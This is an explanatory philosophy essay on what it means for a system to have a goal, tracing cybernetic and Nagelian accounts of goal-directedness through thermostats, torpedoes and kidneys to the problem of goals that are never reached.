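# Goal-Directedness and Goal Failure: Can Having a Goal Be Explained in Non-Teleological Terms?

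## What it means to say that a system has a goal

A system or a piece of behaviour is goal-directed when it is directed towards some outcome, whether or not the outcome occurs. Philosophers treat the subject as part of teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end or goal. According to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990), Christian Wolff coined the word in 1728 for the part of natural philosophy that explains the ends of things. "Teleological" now covers ends, goals, purposes and functions. Few people doubt that humans and cats have goals, but philosophers disagree about what this directedness consists in and whether it could be completely described without mentioning ends.

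The thermostat and the homing missile are stock examples of machines said to have goals. A simple household thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room warms, the strip bends, and at a set temperature it breaks the heating circuit. As the room cools, the strip straightens and closes the circuit again. A homing missile steers by a signal from its target, such as heat, so when the target swerves, the missile swerves too. An engineer will readily say that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees and that the missile's goal is to hit the aircraft. The philosopher Matthew Tugby observes in *Teleology* (2024) that these goals are not much alike, since the missile's is to destroy an external object and the thermostat's is to maintain a condition.

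When an engineer says that a heating system has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees, part of what the engineer means is that the system's activity varies so as to bring that outcome about. On a colder day, the heating would have run for longer. Later writers call this plasticity and persistence. A steady temperature is not enough, since a deep cellar may stay at 12 degrees all year and nobody says that the cellar has a goal. The engineer is also not predicting success, since a guided missile that runs out of fuel before it reaches an aircraft still had the goal of hitting it. Saying that a system has a goal is also supposed to explain what it does. If we know that the missile turned left in order to hit the aircraft, we know why it turned.

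### Goal, function, purpose and intention

Ordinary speech about goals conflates four notions. A coat peg has the function of holding coats, but it doesn't pursue a goal. Tugby argues that pegs and fridge magnets perform functions when people use them but are too simple to behave in a goal-directed way themselves. Parts of animals can also have functions without having goals. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, remarks that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, because antlers are a structure, and only activities, processes and the systems that carry them out can have goals. For example, a swallow's migration has the goal of reaching a warmer climate, and we can equally call this the swallow's goal in flying south.

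When a thing has both a function and a goal, the two are often the same. Saying that a bird's dance has the function of attracting mates means nearly the same as saying that attracting mates is its goal. But the two can differ, as in an example Okasha takes from the philosopher Larry Wright, who in 1973 described freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. Wright held that the goal of the movement is to keep the light around them roughly constant, and that an experimenter can establish this with artificial lamps. The movement's function is to provide some other benefit that varies with light. Wright thought this was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it more likely that the movement helps the plankton avoid predators.

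"Purpose" is the most ambiguous of the four words, because it can mean what somebody has in mind for a thing or what the thing's own behaviour is directed at. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) relied on this difference in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. They pointed out that a clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's hands don't move towards any particular final condition. A gun may serve a definite purpose, but it can also be fired at random, because the aim belongs to the person holding it. They argued that a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different because attaining a goal is intrinsic to how it performs. They called such behaviour "purposeful", by which they meant what most later writers mean by "goal-directed".

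An intention is a state of mind in which an agent represents an outcome and means to bring it about. Forming an intention is one way to acquire a goal, and many philosophers consider it the central way. Philosophers disagree about whether it is the only way. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel thought it was not. He counted a tadpole's development into a frog as goal-directed but, as Okasha reports, could find nothing in the tadpole's genetic material that usefully resembles a desire or a belief.

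### Functions as contributions to goals

Nagel and the philosopher Christopher Boorse held that a part has a function because it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to. On Boorse's 1976 analysis, which Tugby sets out, to say that an item X is performing the function Z in a system S at a time t is to say that X is doing Z at t and that this contributes causally to some goal G of S, where S is a goal-directed system. The thermostat's strip performs the function of gauging temperature because its bending helps to keep the room at 20 degrees. A pocketbook that stops a bullet performs a function on that one occasion, since it contributes to its owner's goal of staying alive. But it does not *have* the function of stopping bullets, because Boorse requires a regular contribution for that.

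The goal-contribution view appeals to goals because many causal contributions are not functions. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. But the beating of the heart also contributes noise to the circulatory system, and mist is disposed to produce rainbows. Cummins answered that which contributions count as functions depends on the capacity under study, and therefore on the interests of whoever does the analysis. The goal-contribution view is stricter, since it counts a contribution as a function only if it serves the goal of a goal-directed system. Moving the tides is not the moon's function, because it serves no such goal.

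Many philosophers of biology reject this account in favour of a selected-effects account, on which a trait's function is the past effect for which natural selection favoured it. This gives a clear standard for malfunction. Hearts exist because they pump, so a heart that fails to pump is malfunctioning. The selected-effects account handles new uses of existing traits less well. Sea turtles dig holes for their eggs with flippers that selection probably did not shape for digging, yet Boorse thinks digging is obviously now one of the flippers' functions.

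If Nagel and Boorse are right, functions can be restated in terms of mechanism and behaviour if and only if goals can. Uncertainty about goals also leads to uncertainty about functions. A bird's eating insects contributes to the survival of the bird, arguably to that of its species and its genes, and to the balance of the insect population, so its function depends on which system is being considered. Their view also rules out defining a system's goal by the functions of its parts, because the definition would be circular.

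### Elimination, reduction and dependence

Not every sceptic about goals denies that there are any, but an eliminativist does. On this view, strictly speaking, nothing has a goal, just as nothing contains phlogiston, and science should drop the word or keep it only as a figure of speech. Bigelow and Pargetter's *Functions* (1987) describes how this reasoning begins in the case of functions. The eliminativist assumes that functions, if there were any, would have to be currently existing properties that have a causal and explanatory role, finds no such properties in the scientific picture, and concludes that there are no functions.

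On a reductive account, goals are real, and having one consists in something that can be specified without teleological terms, just as the temperature of a gas is real and consists in the motion of its molecules. Nagel aimed to give such an account. Suppes (1980), in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, says the important point is that Nagel's analysis of goal-directedness uses neither specifically biological notions nor expressions with a teleological connotation. Tugby describes the resulting world as teleological with a small "t". Some readers go further, and *On Ernest Nagel on Teleology in Biology* counts Nagel as an eliminativist because he thought biologists could acceptably do without teleological terms. The reductive and eliminativist readings are close. Someone who can always say "H₂O" doesn't need the word "water", but water still exists. Likewise, if Nagel's analysis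 succeeds, we don't need teleological terms to describe a thermostat, but it still has a goal.

A third position accepts that goals depend on lower-level facts but denies that they reduce to those facts. Goals depend on them in the sense that two systems could not differ in their goals without also differing in their physical make-up, history or surroundings. It does not follow that having a given goal can be defined without teleological terms. *Mechanism and purpose* defends the related claim that a mechanistic and a teleological explanation of the same phenomenon can each be complete, and that replacing either with the other loses something. Tugby's own position is bolder. He grounds many cases of goal-directedness in powers, which are properties that consist in being ready to produce a certain outcome, and he holds that powers are themselves irreducibly directed at ends, so the more basic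 thing that goals depend on is already teleological.

The last two views are non-reductive, but they disagree with reductionism less about how the mechanism works than one might expect. Reductionists and non-reductionists all expect the thermostat to stop regulating anything if its circuit is cut, so that experiment cannot decide between their views.

### Final causes and self-correcting machines

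Aristotle held that a full explanation of a thing includes its final cause, which is what the thing exists or happens for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised 2026) stresses that Aristotle located the ends of living things inside them, whereas Plato traced such ends to a divine craftsman. Aristotle also explained the motion of nonliving things by their ends, holding that a stone falls because it tends towards its natural place. The new science of the seventeenth century instead explained motion by prior motions and by contact, and it extended this method to living bodies. William Harvey, who worked out the circulation of the blood, compared the swelling of the arteries to the inflation of a glove, and he did not claim to have found what the circulation was for. Mayr (1992), an evolutionary biologist and historian of biology, describes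 mechanists who explained everything by movements and forces and rejected all teleological language as invalid.

Teleological explanation survived the seventeenth century, although in the textbook story Descartes and his contemporaries abolished it. Robert Boyle thought it compatible with mechanical explanation, and Darwin wrote of "final causes" in his notebooks. Still, by the early twentieth century teleology was associated with dubious theories. The biologist Hans Driesch appealed to an "entelechy", and the philosopher Henri Bergson to an *élan vital*, to explain what they thought physics could not. According to the encyclopedia's summary, Mayr listed four standing objections to teleology: it posits a special life-force, requires causes that lie in the future, is incompatible with mechanism for both reasons, and attributes minds to things that have none.

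Machines that correct their own errors made these complaints seem less compelling. During the Second World War, Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived, and Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the 1943 paper grew out of that work. Its central idea was negative feedback, in which a system's distance from its goal at a given moment serves as a signal that controls what the system does next. Nobody thinks a torpedo guided this way contains a life-force, and its builders know the mechanism because they built it.

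Self-regulating devices existed long before the 1940s. *The Things We Do* describes a water clock in which Ktesibios, an engineer of antiquity, kept the level in a vessel constant by much the same means as a modern flush toilet. The new proposal in the 1940s was that one kind of organisation, a signal travelling round a closed path, underlies the behaviour of both animals and machines. If so, the word "goal" could name a respectable scientific property. Biologists soon wanted a respectable word as well, and Colin Pittendrigh proposed "teleonomic" in 1958. According to Hennig's *Teleonomy* (2011), Pittendrigh wanted to let biologists describe a system as directed towards an end without claiming that the end causes anything.

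### Causes that lie in the future

If the hit explains why the missile turned, a later event seems to have caused an earlier one. This objection to explaining behavior by goals would be fatal if it were sound. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology had been discredited chiefly because people had defined it as involving this kind of cause.

Unreached goals show that pursuing a goal does not require backward causation. Suppose that a missile turns left to hit an aircraft, but a defending gun destroys it a second later. The missile never hit the aircraft, so a hit could not have caused the turn. The causes of the turn were already in place. Tugby makes the same point about functions with the example of a knife, which can be for cutting even if it never cuts anything. Now suppose that a second missile, exactly like the first up to the moment of the turn, hits its target. Its turn had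 the same causes as the first missile's, and the later hit was not one of them, so successful pursuit does not require backward causation either.

Several kinds of earlier cause can explain goal-directed behavior. A person's intention comes before the action it causes, and Nagel granted that this is part of the appeal of explaining all goals by intentions. Mayr gave the same role to an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, which exists before the process it guides. In a guided missile, the cause is the circuitry together with the signal it is receiving. Hennig finds nothing in Aristotle's writings to suggest that a final cause must work backwards in time or through a mind that pictures the goal.

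The reply leaves it harder to say why the missile counts as directed *at a hit*. If the account leaves out the future hit, the explanation must rest on facts that hold even when the missile misses, and a left turn takes it toward many places besides the target.

### Three questions

Thermostats and missiles are easy cases of goal-directed systems because engineers designed them that way. Tugby is willing to include the water cycle and the rock cycle, but is unsure what the goal of the solar system could be. Nagel wanted to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, even though it ends up in the same place wherever it is released.

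A system's behaviour can fit more than one goal, which raises the question of what makes one of them its goal. If someone holds a candle near a thermostat's temperature-sensing strip, the heating will stay off while the room freezes. This is a mistake if the thermostat's goal was to keep the room at 20 degrees, but it is the correct response to an overly warm strip if the goal was only to keep the strip at 20 degrees. Before the candle was brought in, the strip and the room were at the same temperature, so both goals required the same behaviour. Calling the thermostat's response a mistake therefore assumes that its goal was to control the temperature of the room.

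Whether a device has a goal might depend on facts such as its actual behaviour, what it would do in other circumstances, its wiring, the history that produced it, or a basic directedness that no other fact captures. Mayr and Nagel both assumed that they could recognise goal-directed processes when they saw them, and tested their analyses against those judgements. Okasha raises the possibility that people are instead projecting goals onto nature. If so, the habit is either a bias that science should shed or a useful way of thinking about complicated things, and the thermostat's goal is partly a fact about the person who attributes it.

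## Nagel and the cyberneticists: goals as flexible, persistent behaviour

Reductionists first tried to define goals without teleological terms by referring to a system's behaviour and present organisation. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow began this programme in 1943. Gerd Sommerhoff, a theoretical biologist, and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite gave it stricter definitions in the early 1950s, and Nagel developed its best-known version in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He returned to it in 1977 in two lectures at Columbia University, which Suppes (2012) discusses in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*. Nagel called this approach the system-property view, and other writers call it cybernetic. It soon became the usual approach. *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness* (1976) reports that most philosophers then working on teleology had tried to replace its terms with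 non-teleological ones, and names only Charles Taylor and Larry Wright as notable exceptions.

### Classifying behaviour from the outside

Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed to study any object by its input, meaning any outside event that modifies the object, and its output, meaning any change the object produces in its surroundings. They ignored the object's internal structure so that one classification could cover animals and machines. They defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Even a thrown stone behaves in this sense, so they had to separate purposeful behaviour from the rest.

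They first divided behaviour into active and passive, according to where its energy comes from. An object behaves actively if it supplies the energy for its own output, as a running cat does. A thrown stone behaves passively because the thrower supplies the energy. A soaring bird also behaves passively, because it controls energy that remains in the air around it. They then divided active behaviour into random and purposeful. Behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. When a torpedo chases a ship, the final condition is contact with the ship. A roulette wheel has no such final condition, by design.

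The phrase "may be interpreted" makes this definition weak. A gambler could interpret a roulette ball as trying to reach number 17, and the definition doesn't rule this out. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that the definition was vague and largely meaningless as an operational test. They kept the concept because they thought voluntary action shows that purposes are physiological facts. When we lift a glass of water to drink, we choose the purpose, and the right muscles contract without our choosing them. The definition also fits a torpedo better than a thermostat, which keeps a room in a certain condition rather than trying to reach something. Their account of how some purposeful behaviour works was more precise.

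### Negative feedback

Suppose a torpedo steers by the sound of a ship's engines, and the ship lies 10 degrees to the left of the torpedo's heading. The torpedo's microphones detect this difference, which engineers call the error, and its steering mechanism turns it left by half that amount. After the turn, the microphones detect an error of only 5 degrees, so the next turn is 2.5 degrees and the one after that 1.25 degrees. If the ship swerves away, the error grows and the torpedo turns more sharply. Feedback is negative when the error causes a change that reduces the error. In positive feedback, which some electrical amplifiers use, the returning signal adds to the input instead of correcting an error.

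Whether the error shrinks depends on the size of the correction. If the current error is *e* and the torpedo corrects a proportion *k* of it, the next error is (1 − *k*)*e*, provided the ship's bearing does not change for other reasons. When *k* is 0.5, the error halves each time. When *k* is 2.5, each error is −1.5 times the last. A ship 10 degrees to the left is then 15 degrees to the right, then 22.5 to the left, and the torpedo swings more and more widely and misses.

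Rosenblueth and colleagues described a light-seeking machine that overshoots in this way, and they noticed a similar pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. These patients show no obvious disturbance at rest, but when one of them lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings further and further from side to side until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues conjectured that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison is only suggestive, but it shows how an engineering idea could lead to a specific hypothesis about the brain.

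The torpedo's "error" is only a difference between two angles, although the word sounds teleological because an error is normally a failure to do what one was supposed to do. We can describe the whole loop in terms of microphones, angles and a rudder. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* explains that the important thing in such a loop is information, not energy. The sound of the ship's engines carries information about where the ship is, but does not push the torpedo towards it. The same paper connects feedback with homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's name for the body's maintenance of steady internal conditions. Rosenblueth had been Cannon's chief collaborator.

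Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. They also recognised purposeful behaviour without feedback, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is probably too fast for signals from the frog to correct once it has begun. This example seems to conflict with their remark that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The likely explanation is that the snake needs signals from the frog before the strike, while a torpedo needs signals from the ship throughout the chase.

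They divided feedback behaviour again according to whether it involves prediction. An amoeba follows the source to which it reacts, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. Hitting a moving target with a stone requires a second-order prediction, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. An animal's senses limit what it can predict. A bloodhound following a trail makes no prediction because it can learn only distance and place from smell, not how the quarry's position is changing.

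### Sommerhoff and Braithwaite

Negative feedback is too narrow to define goal-directedness in general, since a system can compensate for a disturbance before any error arises. Some heating systems have an outdoor temperature sensor, so the boiler burns more fuel when the weather turns cold, before the rooms have cooled. The heating still seems to have the goal of keeping the rooms at 20 degrees. A general definition therefore has to describe what feedback achieves and leave open how a system achieves it.

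Sommerhoff offered such a definition in *Analytical Biology* (1950), using a relation he called directive correlation. Let *E* be a state of the environment, *R* a simultaneous response, and *G* a later outcome. Sommerhoff required some earlier factor, the "coenetic variable", to influence both *E* and *R*. The response is directively correlated with the environment with respect to *G* if, over some range of values of the coenetic variable, each value leads to a matching pair of *E* and *R*, each matching pair leads to *G*, and mismatched pairs do not.

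In the heating system with the outdoor sensor, the earlier factor is the weather, which affects both how much heat the house loses (*E*) and how much the boiler produces (*R*). Suppose the house loses 3 kilowatts on a mild day and 8 on a cold one, and the boiler produces as much heat as the house loses. The rooms stay at 20 degrees on both days, but they would cool on the cold day if the boiler produced only 3 kilowatts. The requirement about mismatched pairs excludes cases in which the outcome would have occurred whatever the system did. A deep cellar that stays at 12 degrees does not qualify, because it has no response that has to match the weather. W. Ross Ashby, another cyberneticist, restated the idea in set theory in 1958 and 1959, according to the index of his notes in ashby.info's *Directive correlation (Sommerhoff)*.

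Braithwaite's definition in *Scientific Explanation* (1953) is simpler. He asked which sets of surrounding conditions would, together with a system's given initial state, causally lead to a goal of a certain type. He called the class of these sets the system's variancy with respect to the goal. Behaviour is plastic if the variancy has more than one member. The sets of conditions have to differ in substance. As Tugby explains, Braithwaite meant that the system could reach the goal in different environments, not just from different starting places in the same environment.

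*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* recounts a later example from Sommerhoff that illustrates both definitions. A rat learns to run through a maze to a box of food. If the experimenter then floods the maze and puts the rat at the entrance, it swims to the food. Swimming uses different muscular movements from running, so the rat can't simply be repeating a learned chain of movements. It reaches the same place even though its movements vary with the conditions. Sommerhoff concluded that when psychologists list an animal's "responses" in different situations, they are really listing its goals.

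Braithwaite's definition is easier to apply than Sommerhoff's but more permissive, because it requires only that the system reach the same outcome in different conditions, not that its response match those conditions. Nagel also required the system to compensate for changes that would otherwise take it away from its goal.

### Plasticity and persistence

Nagel's account rests on two features of behaviour that biologists had already noticed. The Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell discussed the marks of goal-directed activity in a 1945 book, from which *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (2018) reprints an abridged chapter. Russell emphasised that animals persist despite difficulties and use "alternative means towards the same end". This describes goal-directed behaviour well, but it can't serve as a reductive definition because "means" and "end" are teleological words.

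In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) gives definitions that avoid them. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by alternative causal paths. It is persistent with respect to an outcome if, whenever a disturbance within a certain range occurs, the system makes changes that keep it on a causal path to that outcome. A disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system made no such changes. None of these definitions mentions a goal. We choose an outcome, such as a falcon's catching a vole, and ask how the falcon's behaviour relates to it. If the falcon reaches the vole from any corner of the field, its behaviour is plastic. If it changes course when the vole runs or a tree is in the way, its behaviour is persistent.

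Requiring persistence excludes some processes that a broader definition would count as goal-directed. Mayr had defined goal-directed processes as those that a program controls. According to Suppes, Nagel replied in 1977 that control by a program is not enough, and gave the knee-jerk reflex as a counterexample. The nervous system controls the kick, but the reflex lacks persistence, because if someone holds the leg down, the reflex does not raise the foot in some other way.

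### Nagel's formal analysis

Nagel started with a system *S*, its external environment *E*, and a state *G* that *S* either has or could have under certain conditions. As Tugby presents the analysis, *G* must be distinctive of *S* as an integrated system. Next, we identify the components of *S* on which *G* causally depends and call them *A*, *B*, *C* and so on. We represent the possible states of each component by the state variables *Ax*, *By* and *Cz*, which may be quantities, such as a temperature, or qualities, such as open or closed. Together they give the overall state of the system at a time, which Nagel wrote as (*AxByCz*).

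Suppose *S* is in state *G* at time *t*0 and one of the variables changes. Nagel called this change a primary variation if it would take *S* out of *G* when the other variables stayed the same. The system is directively organised, Nagel's term for goal-directed, if its components compensate for a primary variation so that at a later time *t*1 the system is still in *G* or is moving towards it. We add a variable *Fw* for the state of the environment to include outside disturbances. Nagel also required the variables to be independent of one another, chiefly to exclude cases such as a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

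The analysis does not specify a mechanism, so a thermostat that responds to room temperature and a boiler that responds to the weather can both satisfy it. It also covers both standard examples of goal-directed machines, because *G* can be a condition the system maintains, such as a room temperature, or a state it has yet to reach, such as contact with a ship.

### A worked example

Suppose a room is at 20 degrees, and call this state *G*. Disturbances change the room's heat by −5 to +5 units, as when a draught removes heat or a crowd of visitors adds it. A regulator can add or remove heat in response. Suppose also that each unit changes the temperature by 1 degree. If the disturbance is *x* and the regulator's response is *y*, the final temperature is 20 + *x* + *y*, and the room is in *G* only if *x* + *y* = 0.

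At first *x* and *y* are both zero. Then someone opens a window, and *x* becomes −3. If *y* stayed at zero, the temperature would fall to 17 degrees, so opening the window is a primary variation. A regulator that can offset up to 5 units sets *y* to +3, and the room returns to 20 degrees. A regulator that can offset only 2 units sets *y* to +2, and the room settles at 19. Final temperatures for several disturbances are as follows.

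| Heat disturbance (units) | No regulator | Regulator that offsets up to 2 units | Regulator that offsets up to 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 15° | 17° | 20° |
| −3 | 17° | 19° | 20° |
| −2 | 18° | 20° | 20° |
| 0 | 20° | 20° | 20° |
| +2 | 22° | 20° | 20° |
| +5 | 25° | 23° | 20° |

The room with no regulator is at 20 degrees only when nothing disturbs it, so it is not directively organised. The other two rooms are, to different degrees. The stronger regulator absorbs every disturbance from −5 to +5, whereas the weaker one absorbs only those from −2 to +2. Nagel measures directedness by this range of primary variations for which a system can compensate. Tugby reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener, Braithwaite and Nagel all accepted that plasticity and persistence come in degrees. They therefore don't have to say exactly how many disturbances a system must survive to count as having a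 goal, since any number would be arbitrary.

The ranges alone can't rank every pair of systems by how directed they are. The stronger regulator is clearly more directively organised than the weaker one, because its range includes all of the weaker one's. But a heater with no cooling that can offset a loss of up to 5 units can't offset any gain, so its range runs from −5 to 0. The weaker regulator's range runs from −2 to +2, and neither range includes the other. To say which of these two systems is more directed, we would have to decide whether cold draughts matter more than hot crowds, perhaps by asking which are more common. The degree of directedness is also different from the strength of a desire. The weaker regulator's goal is 20 degrees just as much as the stronger one's is, but it can offset only smaller disturbances.

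### The water in the blood

Nagel's biological example was the water content of mammalian blood. Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the body keeps it at about 90%. The system's two main components are the kidneys, which remove water from the blood, and the muscles, which release water into it. In Nagel's terms, *G* is a water content of about 90%, *Ax* is the rate at which the kidneys remove water, and *By* is the rate at which the muscles release it.

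When an animal drinks, the proportion of water in its blood begins to rise. This is a primary variation, because the proportion would stay too high if the kidneys and muscles carried on at the same rates. Instead, the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less, which brings the proportion back down. When the animal sweats, the changes go the other way. The blood is rarely exactly 90% water, but it stays close to that figure unless the system breaks down. *G* is therefore better understood as a narrow band than as a single value, as it is for most real thermostats.

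Here too, the system can compensate for only a limited range of variation. If a person drinks water faster than the kidneys can remove it, the blood becomes dangerously dilute. Within that range, the system meets Nagel's conditions as clearly as the heated room does. We can say this without supposing that the kidneys want anything or that the animal knows how much water its blood contains.

### Two ways of describing the same facts

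If Nagel's analysis is correct, we can restate teleological explanations in non-teleological terms. For example, someone might say that the kidneys are removing more water in order to keep the blood at about 90% water. We can instead say that the blood's water content has risen, that this has caused the kidneys to remove more water, that removing it helps bring the content back to about 90%, and that the body also compensates for a range of other changes in water content. This explanation refers to causes, effects and the organisation of the body, but not to ends.

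Nagel concluded that a teleological explanation and its causal restatement have the same content and differ only in emphasis. The teleological version focuses on the result that the parts help to produce, while the causal version focuses on the conditions that started the process. Nagel compared this to the difference between saying that *Y* is an effect of *X* and saying that *X* is a cause of *Y*. For example, a surgeon deciding whether a patient can manage with one kidney and a pharmacologist looking for a drug that makes the kidneys remove more water can rely on the same facts. The surgeon will want to know what the kidneys contribute, and the pharmacologist will want to know what triggers the increase in water removal.

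If the two kinds of explanation are equivalent, it seems we should be able to turn every causal explanation into a teleological one, yet nobody says that the moon pulls on the sea in order to raise the tides. The difference is that a teleological explanation implies, as the last part of the restatement about the kidneys does, that the system compensates for a range of disturbances. The moon and the sea do not compensate for anything that interferes with the tides. Nagel therefore thought that functional explanations were legitimate wherever the special character of the systems made them appropriate, as a passage quoted by Suppes shows. Biologists use them more often than physicists because biologists study more systems of that kind.

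Nagel also argued that teleological wording is not unique to biology. Physicists can calculate the path of a thrown ball from the forces acting on it at each moment. They can also use an extremal principle to identify the ball's path, out of all the possible paths between two points, by the value of a quantity called the action. The second method can make it sound as though the ball selects the most efficient route, but both methods give the same path. Teleological wording is therefore not evidence of a special kind of cause, or even of a goal.

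Nagel's claim of equivalence is narrow. According to Suppes, Nagel accepted that biology had no real prospect of being fully reduced to physics and chemistry, and held only that its frequent use of teleological explanations does not make it a radically different kind of inquiry. The claim also depends on his analysis of directive organisation. If some systems satisfy his conditions without having goals, or have goals without satisfying them, then his restatement does not fully capture what "in order to" means.

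### Testing for goals in animals and machines

An experimenter can test for plasticity and persistence. As Tugby describes the procedure, the experimenter forms a hypothesis about a system's goal, places the system in different situations, and sees whether its behaviour changes in ways that lead to the same outcome. If we suspect that a heating system's goal is to keep a room at 20 degrees, we can open a window, fill the room with people or wait for winter. The hypothesis gains support if the room keeps returning to 20 degrees, but if it settles at a different temperature each time, we should probably look for another goal.

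We can often identify a system's goal without knowing how the system works inside. Nagel's view of functions needs this, so that we can start from the goal and then investigate how the parts contribute to it.

The same tests apply to organisms and machines, despite the many differences in construction that Rosenblueth and colleagues listed. Organisms consist largely of proteins and other large molecules, while the machines of 1943 consisted mainly of metal. The fastest nerve fibres conduct about a thousand impulses per second, whereas electrical machines could already work at a million cycles per second or more. An engineer building a robot to behave like an animal would have used metal parts and vacuum tubes, not proteins. Yet a cat and a torpedo can both correct their courses by signals from what they are chasing. On the system-property account, this shared pattern of compensation is enough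 for both to have goals.

The account also doesn't require a mind, a designer or any particular history. Two heating systems that respond to disturbances in the same way have the same goal, even if one was built in a factory and the other formed by accident. Tugby points out that reductionists have a good reason to leave designers' intentions out of the definition, since an intention is itself directed at an end. An experimenter can therefore gather evidence about a system's goal by examining the system as it is now, although that evidence is much stronger when the system has reached the same outcome by several routes than when it has never reached it.

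## The problem of goals that are never reached

A falcon that chases a vole and loses it was still trying to catch it. This is hard to explain on the system-property account, which defines a goal by a pattern of behaviour that ends with the system reaching that goal.

1. Behaviour is directed at an outcome only if it is plastic and persistent with respect to that outcome.
2. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes.
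3. Some behaviour is directed at an outcome that the system never achieves.
4. So some behaviour is directed at an outcome without being plastic with respect to it, which contradicts the first premise.

The first premise states the account, so a reductionist has to reject the second or the third. Rejecting the third is unattractive, because it implies that nothing has a goal that it fails to reach. If a gun destroyed a missile one second before it would have hit an aircraft, the missile never had a goal, but it would have had one if the gunner had fired too late. Whether the missile had a goal at launch would then depend on what happened later, whereas Nagel wanted goal-directedness to be a present property of a system.

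Reductionists have more room to dispute the second premise. When we say that a system "achieves" an outcome, we may mean that it does so on this occasion or that systems of its kind often do. Reductionists can also require less than achievement. Nagel required only that a disturbed system later be in the state *G* or moving towards it, and the missile was moving towards the aircraft until the gun fired. The objection is therefore strongest where a system neither reaches its goal nor gets closer to it.

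### From Taylor to Nissen

The 1943 paper that began the reductionist programme already described goals that are never reached. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that their light-seeking machine, swinging further and further to each side, "will miss the goal", and that the purpose of the patient who spills the water will not be fulfilled. But they defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that we may interpret as directed to a final condition. If "directed to" means that the behaviour ends in that condition, neither the machine nor the patient had a goal. If it means something else, the definition uses a teleological term without explaining it.

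Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, began the criticism in 1950 with *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He called the 1943 paper highly original and provocative but objected to most of it. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to accept little in their paper. They listed among his targets their statement that a system may reach a final condition. According to Tugby, Taylor raised the problem of failed and missing goals in a second 1950 paper.

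Israel Scheffler developed the problem in *Thoughts on teleology* (1958, usually cited as 1959) and again in a 1963 book. Morton Beckner also raised it in 1959, David Hull in 1973 and Douglas Ehring in 1984. In 1997 Lowell Nissen labelled the theories of Braithwaite and others "trial and success" and complained that they leave out "the large amount of behavior directed to goals never reached".

In *Function and Teleology* (2008), Garson calls this the problem of goal-failure and says it arises because most accounts assume success, often without stating it. He reports that goal-directedness largely fell out of favour among philosophers of biology in the early 1970s, partly because of such conceptual difficulties and partly because evolutionary explanations had come to dominate the field.

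### A dog in a cave

In Scheffler's first example, a dog trapped in a cave paws at the door but never gets out. Tugby regards this as a prime example of goal-directed behaviour, and most people would readily say that the dog is trying to leave.

The pawing scratches the door, makes a noise and tires the dog, but none of these effects seems to be what the dog is after. The dog may also vary its behaviour by pushing, digging at the edge of the door or barking, and we would normally describe these as different ways of trying to get out. On the system-property account, though, they count as plasticity with respect to getting out only if at least some of them lead out, and none does. The dog does succeed in scratching the door from wherever it stands. So if we go only by the outcomes the dog reaches, we have better evidence that its goal is to scratch the door than that its goal is to leave the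 cave.

### Different kinds of failure

The dog fails because something stands in its way. Other systems fail for other reasons, and a theory that explains one kind of failure may not explain another.

When something interferes with a system that is already on course, a reductionist can point to what the system did before the interference. The missile that the gun destroyed may have corrected its course several times. Decoys are harder for the reductionist to explain. Tugby gives the example of a missile that misses because its target emits countermeasures. Suppose these are flares that burn hotter than the aircraft's engines. The missile turns towards a flare, follows it and hits it. Its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to the flare, so the account seems to imply that the missile reached its goal. Tugby thinks it is still correct to say that the goal was to destroy the aircraft.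 A reductionist could answer that the missile's own goal is only to reach the strongest source of heat, and that hitting the aircraft is the goal of the people who launched it. That answer is plausible for a missile but less plausible for a trout that takes an angler's artificial fly, because we want to say that the trout was after food and made a mistake.

In a critique of Nagel, Ehring describes a bird of prey that systematically misses and usually wounds its prey instead of killing it. The bird does this from any direction and despite the prey's attempts to escape, so its behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to wounding. Nagel's account therefore implies that the bird's goal is to wound, but by hypothesis its goal is to kill. We might ask what justifies that hypothesis. We would have some reason to doubt that the bird was trying to kill if it struck once and flew away, whereas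 repeated strikes at an already wounded animal would suggest that a wound was not enough. The example is most troubling for the reductionist if we assume that nothing in the bird's behaviour reveals whether its goal is to kill or to wound.

Undamped feedback, in which a system's corrections are too strong, also makes the system miss its goal systematically, but the system doesn't settle into a stable outcome that could be mistaken for the goal. A torpedo that overcorrects gets further and further from hitting the ship, so it does not satisfy even Nagel's weaker requirement that the system be moving towards *G*. Yet each turn responds to the ship's position and starts in the ship's direction, so the torpedo still seems to be pursuing the ship, though badly.

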